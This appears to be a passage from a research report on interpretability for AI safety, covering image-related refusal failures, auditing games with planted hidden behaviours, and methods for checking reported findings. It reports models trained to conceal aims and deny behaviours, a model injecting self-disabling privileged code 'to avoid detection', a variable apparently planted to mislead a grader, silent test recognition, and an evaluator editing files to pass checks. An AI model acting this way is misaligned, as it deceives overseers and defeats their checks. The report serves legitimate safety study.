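The models also responded more reliably to harmful words inside a picture than to harmful scenes. With the neutral sentence, InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of harmful pictures and 89.2% of pictures that contained harmful text. The model probably read the words and used the mechanism it had learned for written text.

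These rates are a better measure of safety than the low refusal rates for harmful pictures with harmless questions. Those questions were unrelated to the pictures, so answering them was often reasonable. With the neutral sentence, refusal rates for harmful pictures ranged from 10% to 93% across models.

### Do pictures need more directions than text?

The same researchers also claim that safety for text occupies about five directions in activation space, while safety for pictures occupies at least 50. They found the directions that best separate harmful inputs from safe ones and removed the first k of them:

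h′ = h − Σ (h · vᵢ)vᵢ

Here v₁, …, v_k are the directions. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in percentage points:

| Directions removed | Text | Random, text | Pictures | Random, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

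After subtracting the effect of removing random directions, the effect for pictures is 25 points when researchers remove one direction and 28 when they remove 50. Without that subtraction, the effect grows considerably, mostly because removing more directions removes more of the activation, whichever directions the researchers choose.

The text result is also hard to interpret because removing 100 directions reduced refusals by only four points more than removing random ones. These directions may separate harmful text from safe text with little effect on refusal. The neuron ablations are therefore better evidence of a difference between text and pictures. But they covered only the language model, so they do not show what safety information the image encoder or projector may have lost.

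### How a picture shifts activations

Other researchers compare a model's activations on a request with and without a picture. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) used text alone to set a boundary between the activations for safe and unsafe requests. Adding a picture moved most requests, including unsafe ones, to the safe side, so the model treated the unsafe requests as less risky than they were.

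This shift overlaps only partly with the direction for refusing text. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the cosine between the two in 15 settings. It was positive every time and averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. At that average, about 12% of the shift's squared length (0.35 squared) lies along the refusal direction.

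Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, studied the rest of the shift in three models that accept text, images, sound and video. They calculated a refusal direction r in the usual way, but from harmful written requests only, comparing those the model refused with those it answered. They also took the average difference g₀ between the same requests in other modalities and in text, then removed its component along r:

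g = g₀ − ((g₀ · r) / ‖r‖²) r

For example, if r = (2, 0) and g₀ = (−1, 3), then g = (0, 3). Suppose a harmful picture has the activation (1, 5). Subtracting 0.2 × g gives (1, 4.4), which is just as far along the refusal direction as before. If the model now refuses, later layers must have produced the refusal from the corrected activation.

Guo and colleagues found that, after the correction, later layers moved harmful inputs towards refusal much more than harmless ones. The models had therefore kept at least some of the information needed to recognise the danger, and the text refusal direction was still useful for other modalities.

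The researchers also found that the larger the shift, the harder it was to distinguish refused from answered requests along the refusal direction. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because pictures differ from text in many other ways. The intervention shows more directly that the shift contributes to the failure.

They compared their adaptive correction with an earlier method that removes the part of the shift along the refusal direction. The table gives the percentage of harmful image requests that each model answered, counting only requests it had understood:

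| Model | No correction | Along the refusal direction | Rest of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1% | 53.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4% | 70.7% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8% | 54.1% | 48.5% |

Both corrections helped, but Qwen3-Omni-30B still answered nearly half the requests. Either the estimate of the shift was too crude or something else also weakened refusal. Subtracting too much of the shift made the models worse at ordinary tasks, which limited how strong the correction could be.

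The kind of answer a user requests also matters. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* found that, along the refusal direction, harmful requests to mark something on a picture lay closer to harmless requests than matching harmful requests for a text answer did. Both kinds of request came with a picture, so the presence of an image cannot explain the difference.

### Comparing safety with and without pictures

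Behavioural tests often find lower safety with images, but many of the comparisons differ in more than the presence of images. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models had an average safety rate of 71.6% on text benchmarks and 54.5% on multimodal ones, while closed models averaged 72.6% and 60.0%. The text and multimodal benchmarks contained different requests, and only some of the models were tested on both, so the drop cannot be attributed to images alone.

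Guo and colleagues presented requests with the same meaning in several formats. Qwen3-Omni-30B answered 83.8% of the harmful requests it understood when they came as images, 74.4% as video and 20.8% as sound. The same language model handled all three formats, so sharing one doesn't guarantee similar safety across modalities.

Attaching even an uninformative image can change whether a model refuses a harmful request. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found this effect in some, but not all, of the four hosted and seven open-weight models it tested. For Qwen3-VL-2B, adding a blank image raised the refusal rate for harmful written requests from 85.6% to 95.6%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a blank image lowered the rate from 90.7% to 85.2%, and a harmful image lowered it further, to 76.9%. Without the blank-image comparison, a tester would have attributed the whole 13.8-point drop to the harmful content.

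A hosted service may also have a separate moderation filter, in which case differences in its refusals may be weak evidence about the model's own mechanisms.

### A danger signal that barely uses the picture

An interpretability agent could easily make a similar mistake by concluding that an accurate probe shows how a model represents the combination of a picture and text. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish harmless inputs, openly toxic inputs and inputs whose toxicity comes from combining a picture with text. The probe for Qwen3.5-9B was about 88% accurate.

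The researchers then removed one modality at a time. For inputs in the third group, the probe assigned the correct category an average probability of 0.81 with both modalities, 0.82 with text alone and 0.29 with the image alone. The probe was mostly detecting something in the text.

To isolate information that comes from the combination, they calculated

q = h_both − h_picture − h_text + μ

where h is the activation for each version of the input and μ is the average activation for harmless pairs. If the picture and text each contributed independently, their contributions would cancel. In LlavaGuard, a model for judging image safety, a probe on q gave an average probability of 0.86 with both modalities and only 0.02 without the picture. This is much better evidence of a signal that depends on the combination. In Qwen3.5-9B, the equivalent probe still gave a higher probability without the picture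 (0.72) than with it (0.69).

The benchmark may explain part of the problem. An ordinary probe on LlavaGuard also gave an average probability of 0.87 from text alone, so the wording may often reveal the category. An agent that reports a multimodal danger feature should therefore repeat the measurement without the picture, and with different pictures paired with the same text.

### What a text result predicts about pictures

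Suppose an auditor finds that fine-tuning has made a model answer more dangerous written requests. To predict that it will also answer more dangerous requests with pictures, she needs three premises:

- The fine-tuning damaged a mechanism that the model uses for both text and pictures.
- Before the damage, dangerous pictures activated that mechanism strongly enough to cause some refusals.
- No other mechanism will refuse the requests instead.

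The ablation results partly support the first premise for many models. The second premise fails for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which refused few harmful pictures even before the ablation. The third is doubtful for Qwen3-VL-2B, because many of its picture refusals remained after the text neurons were ablated.

Passing text tests is limited evidence that a model handles images safely, even if it uses one mechanism for both modalities. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal danger score reaches 5. A written request scores 8 and an equivalent request with a picture scores 6, so the model refuses both. Fine-tuning then lowers every score by 2. The written request now scores 6 and the model still refuses it, but the request with the picture scores 4 and the model answers. A text test would give the same result before and after fine-tuning, so it would not reveal the new risk.

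An auditor who measured the score inside the model on written requests would see it fall from 8 to 6 and have a reason to test pictures. Real models don't have a single score with a known threshold, but positions along a refusal direction might give a similar warning.

The table summarises what follows under three possible arrangements:

| Evidence or action | Same mechanism, equally strong | Same mechanism, weaker for pictures | Separate mechanisms |
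|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails text tests | It will probably fail with pictures | It will probably fail with pictures, perhaps more often | Pictures need their own tests |
| The model passes text tests | It will probably pass with pictures | Pictures need their own tests | Pictures need their own tests |
| Developers improve safety using text | Picture safety should improve too | Picture safety may improve somewhat | Picture safety may not improve |

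The current evidence best fits the middle column, though some mechanisms are separate. The balance differs between models, so developers can't assume a result for one model applies to another. Text tests are still worth running because they take few resources and may reveal damage that also affects images, but passing them is not enough to approve a model that accepts images.

Picture tests are most informative when testers keep the request as constant as possible. They could present it in words alone, with a blank picture, and with the relevant picture. They could also replace the picture with a written description, as in the test proposed for the laboratory student, to help separate a general weakness from a problem with images.

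### What this means for screening training data

If text and images share a safety mechanism, harmful training text can make a model less safe with images, so developers of an image assistant would need to screen its text-only data as carefully as its image data. If the mechanisms are separate, screening the text would protect less against dangerous images, and developers would need to focus more on the image data.

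Even if text and images rely on separate safety neurons, training on text could still harm image processing. For example, Amjith and colleagues found that training on number sequences added a constant vector to their student models. That vector could affect how the models process images without passing through any safety neuron, and no content filter would have caught the number sequences that produced it.

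A sentence and a picture that are each harmless can be dangerous together, so a filter that checks them separately may accept both. A filter based on a probe like the one for Qwen3.5-9B could also fail if it relied mainly on the text, even if it was accurate on a benchmark. Developers could test for this reliance by changing only the picture.

### Existence, frequency and harm

One reproducible example is enough to show that a model can answer a dangerous request that includes a picture. A benchmark can show that the model answers many of the requests its designers chose, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a million conversations that include pictures, and 100 of them contain requests like those in the benchmark. A model that answered 84% of these would give 84 dangerous answers, fewer than one per 10,000 conversations. That rate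 could rise quickly if people learned about the weakness and used it deliberately.

Results also depend on how researchers choose and count requests. The study of text and picture neurons used 472 harmful requests that models reliably refused in writing. These requests are useful for comparing modalities but don't represent everything users ask. Guo and colleagues' main benchmark excludes requests that the model did not understand. If a model understood 60% of requests and answered 80% of those, its reported failure rate would be 80%, although it answered only 48% of all requests.

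The harm from an answer depends on what it contains and what someone does with it, but a vague answer and detailed instructions may both count as failures to refuse. Tang and colleagues found that models sometimes began a harmful answer, then warned of the danger. When the researchers allowed longer answers, the refusals tended to appear near the end. A test that looked only for a refusal could count such an answer as safe, even though the user had already received the dangerous part.

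## Does looking inside reveal hidden behaviour that questioning a model misses?

Testers can count only the dangerous answers they trigger, and a model may deny a hidden behaviour when asked. Internal analysis might help, but in a real audit, auditors can't check how well it worked. If they find nothing, the model may be safe or they may have missed something.

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and investigators try to find it. Unlike in a real audit, the researchers know the right answer, so they can check the investigators' findings and compare how well people or agents do with different tools.

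Later games build on one from 2025, in which Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of four human teams discovered the aim, using tools that included sparse autoencoders. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. People who have learned the answer can't play again, so Bricken and colleagues replaced them with AI agents. Their game still used the model that Marks and colleagues had trained, and results from a single model could easily depend on its peculiarities.

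### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 target models built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with 14 hidden behaviours between them. These behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, deferring to users who are wrong, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They fine-tuned one version of the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. Asking the models trained on documents about the behaviour often revealed it, which would have made the game too easy.

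The researchers therefore collected prompts that produced confessions and had a language model rewrite the answers to remove the admissions. They trained half the models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with KTO, a method that learns from good and bad examples, using the original confessions as the bad ones. The KTO models confessed less.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most settings it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. In each setting, the agent investigated each model 16 times, for a total of 896 runs.

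This scoring is generous because a run with one right guess and nine false alarms counts as a success, whereas a real auditor would have to follow up all ten guesses. This matters less when comparing tools, since the agent had ten guesses with each.

### Black-box tools found more

Three of the black-box tools exploit the format of a conversation. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of an answer and the target continues it. In user sampling, the target writes the user's message instead of its own, and in text completion, it continues raw text outside any conversation. These tools helped only when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the target's responses, an arrangement called scaffolding.

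| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering towards honesty was one of five white-box tools. Another steered the target towards the activations it has when it starts to confess. The agent could also have sparse autoencoder features, the words that a middle layer would predict (a method called the logit lens), or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The next table gives the average effect of the five tools, in percentage points relative to ordinary chat:

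| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Trained on rewritten answers | Trained with KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 (from 40.2% to 46.9%) | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Change of less than 1 | −3.8 |

White-box tools therefore helped on the easiest group of models and had little effect or did some harm on the rest. The best black-box result also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will probably write similar ones when it continues raw text. A real model may acquire a dangerous tendency without reading any description of it, in which case text completion would have less to recover. On the hardest group, trained on conversations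 and with KTO, no white-box or black-box tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The comparison may also understate the value of internal analysis. The autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools returned readings from 50 fixed, generic prompts, so the agent couldn't apply them to a conversation that had made it suspicious. The scaffolded tools, by contrast, accepted a hint about what to explore.

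Internal analysis sometimes helped a great deal. With ordinary chat, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, but in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

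No white-box tool helped find the hidden behaviour in the models that gave Anthropic's researchers only praise. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another, because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The white-box readings came from generic prompts, which may never have activated anything related to this behaviour.

### Why good evidence did not help the agent

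Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave a tool's output directly to a language model and asked it for ten guesses. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, and the researchers suggest three reasons for this.

The agent often hardly used the tool it was given. It never called text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could prefill the target's response, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. Scaffolding compensated for this by generating varied prompts for the agent.

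Some tools distracted the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with ordinary chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models claim faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. On the easiest group of models, steering lowered success by 11 points.

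Agents also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. It made the same kind of mistake with black-box evidence when Petri summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent took this for flattery.

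All three problems also affected black-box tools, so they reflect the agent as much as the value of internal evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues think scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable.

### Some planted behaviours are easier to find than others

Questioning exposes a model's bias more easily when the bias appears in the model's written reasoning. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited clinical models with planted biases. Its success with black-box tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the audited model openly used the bias in its written reasoning. Auditors therefore probably have the most to gain from internal analysis when the bias doesn't appear there.

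How well internal methods work also depends on how the model was trained. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks: a preference for Italian food, false beliefs about baking cakes, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each until the quirk appeared about equally often. Even so, activation oracles, steering and two methods for reading words from activations worked much better on some versions than on others.

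One of the seven methods worked the quirk into data from the model's original training instead of adding a separate training stage afterwards. This is closer to how a real fault might arise, and it often made the quirk harder to find. The quirk was generally much harder still to find in models that learned it from another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of their main results.

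These models had only about a billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones. An auditing game will also overstate how well the same tools work on a real fault if its planted behaviours are unusually easy to read from activations.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that arose naturally. Their system, CHIVE, gives a target model thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 answers to each. A language model looks for surprising behaviour. An agent then proposes causes, edits the prompt to test them, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

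For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers about a short program. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the model did so in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. A second agent, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also call an interpretability tool up to five times. These predictors could read activations but not edit the prompt or steer the model, since that would have come close to running the experiment.

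The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had introduced in May. It consists of two language models. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a written description, and a reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

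‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so a description does well if it preserves the information in the activation. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be true, and in practice the verbaliser often invents details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its general themes are more reliable, as are claims that it repeats at several positions in the text.

The table gives the AUROC of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B (0.5 is chance):

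| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and had another model optimise the prompts overnight, but neither change improved the results.

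The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say the edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but only 3 of 479 true claims came with a description that explicitly stated that one caused the other. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter.

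Karvonen and colleagues think this is why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow quirk leaves traces that have nothing to do with the current prompt. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active just before the answer but appears nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, the concepts "maximum" and "minimum" are already in the prompt, so the auditor learns very little from finding them in the activations.

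The study has a narrower scope than an audit. Each behaviour was already visible, and a simple edit could change it, whereas a hidden behaviour may never have appeared in a transcript. The predictors also could not use steering or ablation, so the study did not test those methods. But the results are strong evidence that reading activations with current tools adds little when someone wants to know why a model gave a particular answer.

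Defenders of these tools often argue that the tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at establishing whether they are true. Karvonen and colleagues tested this claim on four of the case studies published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

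Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two models too old to have been trained on the published explanation, and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour and both models, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. But an auditor still has to find out which guess is right, and in the Russian case the internal evidence gave the auditor a reason to search the training data for a particular fault.

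### What Anthropic found inside its own models

Developers can examine their own models before release, and they publish some of their findings in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reports several cases where activations contained something the transcript did not.

In one case, an early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to inject code that would run with higher privileges, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave the plausible explanation that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The verbaliser's description of the step was "cleanup to avoid detection", and features related to strategic manipulation were active. This internal evidence made the innocent explanation less likely, but the injection was already visible in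 the transcript, where the model had called its own approach "sneaky".

Another case depended more on the model's internals. During training, the model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and it added an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`. Nothing it wrote explained why. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader that the variable might mislead. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning caused the model to add the variable, so the descriptions remain a plausible interpretation.

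Anthropic ran causal tests on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. It cut off real transcripts just before the destructive step, then steered the model as it continued them. Steering towards calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, while steering towards frustration or a careful persona had the opposite effect. Someone reading the transcripts would have been unlikely to guess these effects.

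The same research shows that a feature's label can mislead auditors about how the feature affects behaviour. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, because the model treated the search as dangerous and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced it, because the model no longer came up with that approach and used ordinary methods instead.

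In most of these cases, somebody had already noticed the behaviour, and internal analysis helped to explain it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a similar case. It reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless actions and that its internals indicate that it is aware these actions are transgressive. These findings come from one developer using tools its own staff helped build, so outside confirmation would make them more convincing.

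### When a model recognises the test

The best argument for internal analysis is that a model can realise it is being tested without saying so. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 tests but silently recognises 80 of them as tests. If it misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real, its misbehaviour rate in those situations is 1 in 20. Nobody could calculate that rate from the transcripts, because they don't show which tests the model recognised.

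For Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed the test scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation and found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the remaining turns. In most of these, the model had not mentioned being tested. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions at the company showed such signs.

In one example, a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium on an illegal marketplace. The model refused, citing nuclear proliferation as if the request were real, while the verbaliser described the situation as a safety evaluation.

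The model's belief is not directly observable, so nobody can check these readings against a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead varied conditions that should make a model more or less suspicious. Signs of awareness were more common in tests than in real use and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic, even when the model said almost nothing about being tested. This is good indirect evidence for the readings, but a separate probe that Anthropic built for the same purpose was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

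To see whether awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the related directions in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated its tests. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. Random directions had smaller effects. Deception rose only slightly, and the overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of two earlier Claude models. The original tests therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but suppressing its awareness did not reveal a severe hidden danger.

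Black-box testers can also make their scenarios more realistic. But if the model then stops mentioning that it might be in a test, they can't tell whether the new scenario convinced it or whether it still suspects a test and doesn't say so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that such a model has become harder to monitor and evaluate. If models continue to get better at recognising tests, this problem will grow, and any internal method that can reliably detect when a model suspects a test will become more valuable.

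Barez and colleagues accept much of this argument but treat internal analysis as one method among many, to use alongside behavioural evaluation. They warn that partial understanding of a model could lead to false confidence, and that internal analysis could draw resources away from other safety work.

The evidence favours both questioning a model and examining its internals. Black-box tools were clearly better at finding the behaviours planted in AuditBench, and they are easier to apply because they need no access to activations. They are poorly suited to detecting a suspicion that never appears in the model's output. The disagreement is mainly about how common such unspoken reasoning will become, and whether internals-based tools that now produce false details can become reliable enough to trust when no other method can check their results.

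### An auditing game for pictures or sound

All of these games and audits used language models that worked with text. There seems to be no published auditing game that requires investigators to use images or sound, although a small or very recent one could easily have gone unnoticed. The nearest match is *WorldAuditBench* (2026), in which agents audit three-dimensional environments rather than other models. They explore through first-person images and look for faults such as a wall they can walk through.

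An auditing game for vision-language models would need target models whose hidden behaviour depends on what a picture shows. For example, researchers might train a model to give unsafe laboratory advice only when the picture contains a centrifuge. They would need to plant each behaviour in several ways, because the results of AuditBench and *The Model Organism Lottery* varied so much with how the target models were trained. One of these ways should use only text for training, to test whether auditors can find a trait that a model learned in one modality and shows in another.

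The trigger in an auditing game should also be part of the scene. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe that almost perfectly detected malicious instructions visibly laid over what a computer-using agent saw. Such a probe may only be detecting the overlay. Similarly, if the trigger were a coloured square in the corner of the picture, a tool could succeed by detecting the square and still be useless for finding a model's response to an object in the scene, such as a centrifuge.

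A black-box agent would need tools for generating and editing pictures, as MAIA has, and for testing many variations at once. A white-box agent would need tools for reading activations at the positions that represent the picture, on inputs it chooses. If one agent could choose its pictures and the other had to work from a fixed set, the comparison would repeat a weakness of AuditBench.

Scoring should require a method to identify both the behaviour and its trigger, since "gives unsafe advice" would be little help to a developer who doesn't know when it happens. The test should also include models with no planted behaviour and penalise false alarms. The student models that Amjith and colleagues trained on number sequences could serve as easy first targets, since their traits are known.

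For sound, the planted behaviour could depend on something a transcript leaves out. For example, a model might give riskier medical advice when the speaker sounds calm than when the same words sound anxious. An agent that could only type questions would never find this. A black-box agent with a good speech generator might find it quickly, so a white-box agent would need to outperform that agent to show that looking inside the model helps.

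## How would a reported finding be checked?

When an agent reports a risk in an ordinary model, reviewers have no answer key like the one in an auditing game, so they have to test the agent's evidence. It makes sense to start with the tests that take little work, because a report that fails one of those doesn't need the ones that take more.

### Rerunning the code and tracing the numbers

A reviewer can start by running the agent's code and checking that it produces each number in the report. *The Story is Not the Science*, which appeared in February 2026, describes MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that does this for interpretability research. It judges a project on three criteria, each with a checklist of yes-or-no questions:

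- Coherence: do the conclusions match the results, and did the researchers do what they planned?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a fresh session of the model get the same results without seeing the original report?
- Generalisability: does the finding hold for a new model, new data or a related task?

The fresh session can't see the report because an agent that knows the expected number could work backwards from it.

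The researchers tried MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of them, ten by repeating known work and ten by investigating open questions, and people wrote the remaining ten. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

Some of the errors would have misled anyone who read only the report. One agent studied the circuit that completes sentences such as "John gave a drink to" and concluded that the results strongly supported its hypothesis. But in the agent's own test, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The agent's code used only the first 20 examples, which its report didn't mention. Among the projects by people, one lacked the code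 for two experiments described in its paper, and another included a notebook file that wouldn't open.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. It caught 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, and reported 51 others. In one of the 20 it missed, an agent presented a figure of +0.13 as an average over several tasks, although it came from a single translation task. In another project, an expert objected that an agent had switched models without explanation. MechEvalAgent read the code and found that the switch happened only when the first model failed to load.

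Much of MechEvalAgent's agreement with the experts depended on running the code. Agreement fell to about 45% when it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. MechEvalAgent was also faster, usually needing less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a person's, while the experts took 2.2 hours per project on average.

These figures are encouraging but not very firm. Only one expert, who was also an author of the paper, reviewed each project. MechEvalAgent ran three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it, which tends to increase the number of extra problems. The experts rated the quality of just one run, so some of the 51 may be false alarms. In early versions, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions. Stricter prompts almost stopped this, but it is safer to give the evaluator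 a copy and no access to the original.

Successfully rerunning an experiment can't reveal a flaw in its design. For example, if the filter in Mechanist's laboratory experiment let bad advice through, the same code would probably let it through again.

### Comparing with random components

Removing almost any part of a model does some damage, so the effect of removing one part means little unless a reviewer compares it with the effect of removing others. One agent in the MechEvalAgent study claimed to have found the circuit that recognises unanswerable questions, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

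Random components used for comparison should be the same size as the reported ones. *Mechanist* compares each set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) with 20 random sets of the same number of heads. It also compares each set with 20 random selections of the same number of parameters, since parameters scattered through the model might matter more or less than whole heads.

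Even a matched comparison can mislead if the agent has searched many components and reports the best one. Suppose that 100 heads have no real role in a behaviour, and that their measured effects vary by chance in a bell curve. Each has a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard deviations above the average. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so an agent that tries all 100 will usually find a head that beats the random ones by that margin. It can avoid this mistake by requiring a large effect as well, or by testing the chosen head again on new data.

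### Removing the belief heads

Mechanist's study of beliefs used only text and did not look for a safety risk, but it is a good example of a causal check with explicit rules. Its main subject was Pythia-1B, a small open language model. Mechanist gave the model statements such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles", when the real location was New Jersey. It then set two tasks:

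- In the belief task, the model completes "James thinks the final is held in", and the right answer is Los Angeles.
- In the reality task, it completes "In reality, the final is held in", and the right answer is New Jersey.

A third task asks for the plain fact without mentioning James. The model is scored as correct if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong answer, so guessing would score 0.5. Mechanist used 227 facts, and for the first two tasks it attributed each false belief in turn to James, Mary and "I".

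To choose which heads to remove, Mechanist estimated how sensitive the right answer was to each parameter θᵢ:

Fᵢ = average of (∂s/∂θᵢ)²

Here s is the log probability of the right answer. It combined these scores within each head and excluded heads that were also important for plain facts. The top head for the belief task was L4.H1, head 1 in layer 4. L9.H1, L7.H5 and L12.H1 were among the highest for the reality task.

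A high score only nominates a head, because it estimates the effect of very small changes. Mechanist therefore ablated the heads by setting their output to zero. It also measured perplexity on ordinary text, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting the next token. The table compares the published results with Mechanist's rules for calling a mechanism localised:

| Requirement | L4.H1 (belief task) | Three heads together (reality task) |
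|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy falls by at least 0.30 | Met: 0.86 to 0.34, a fall of 0.52 | Met: 0.78 to 0.21, a fall of 0.57 |
| The fall is more than two standard deviations beyond the average for random heads | No figures, but random heads had "little" effect | No figures, but random heads had "little" effect |
| Accuracy on the other task falls by at most 0.10 | Met: 0.78 to 0.71, a fall of 0.07 | Met: 0.86 to 1.00, a rise |
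| Plain-fact accuracy falls by at most 0.10 | No figures | No figures |
| Perplexity stays within 1.05 times the original | Met: 7.96 to 8.05, or 1.01 times | Met: 7.96 to 8.23, or 1.03 times |

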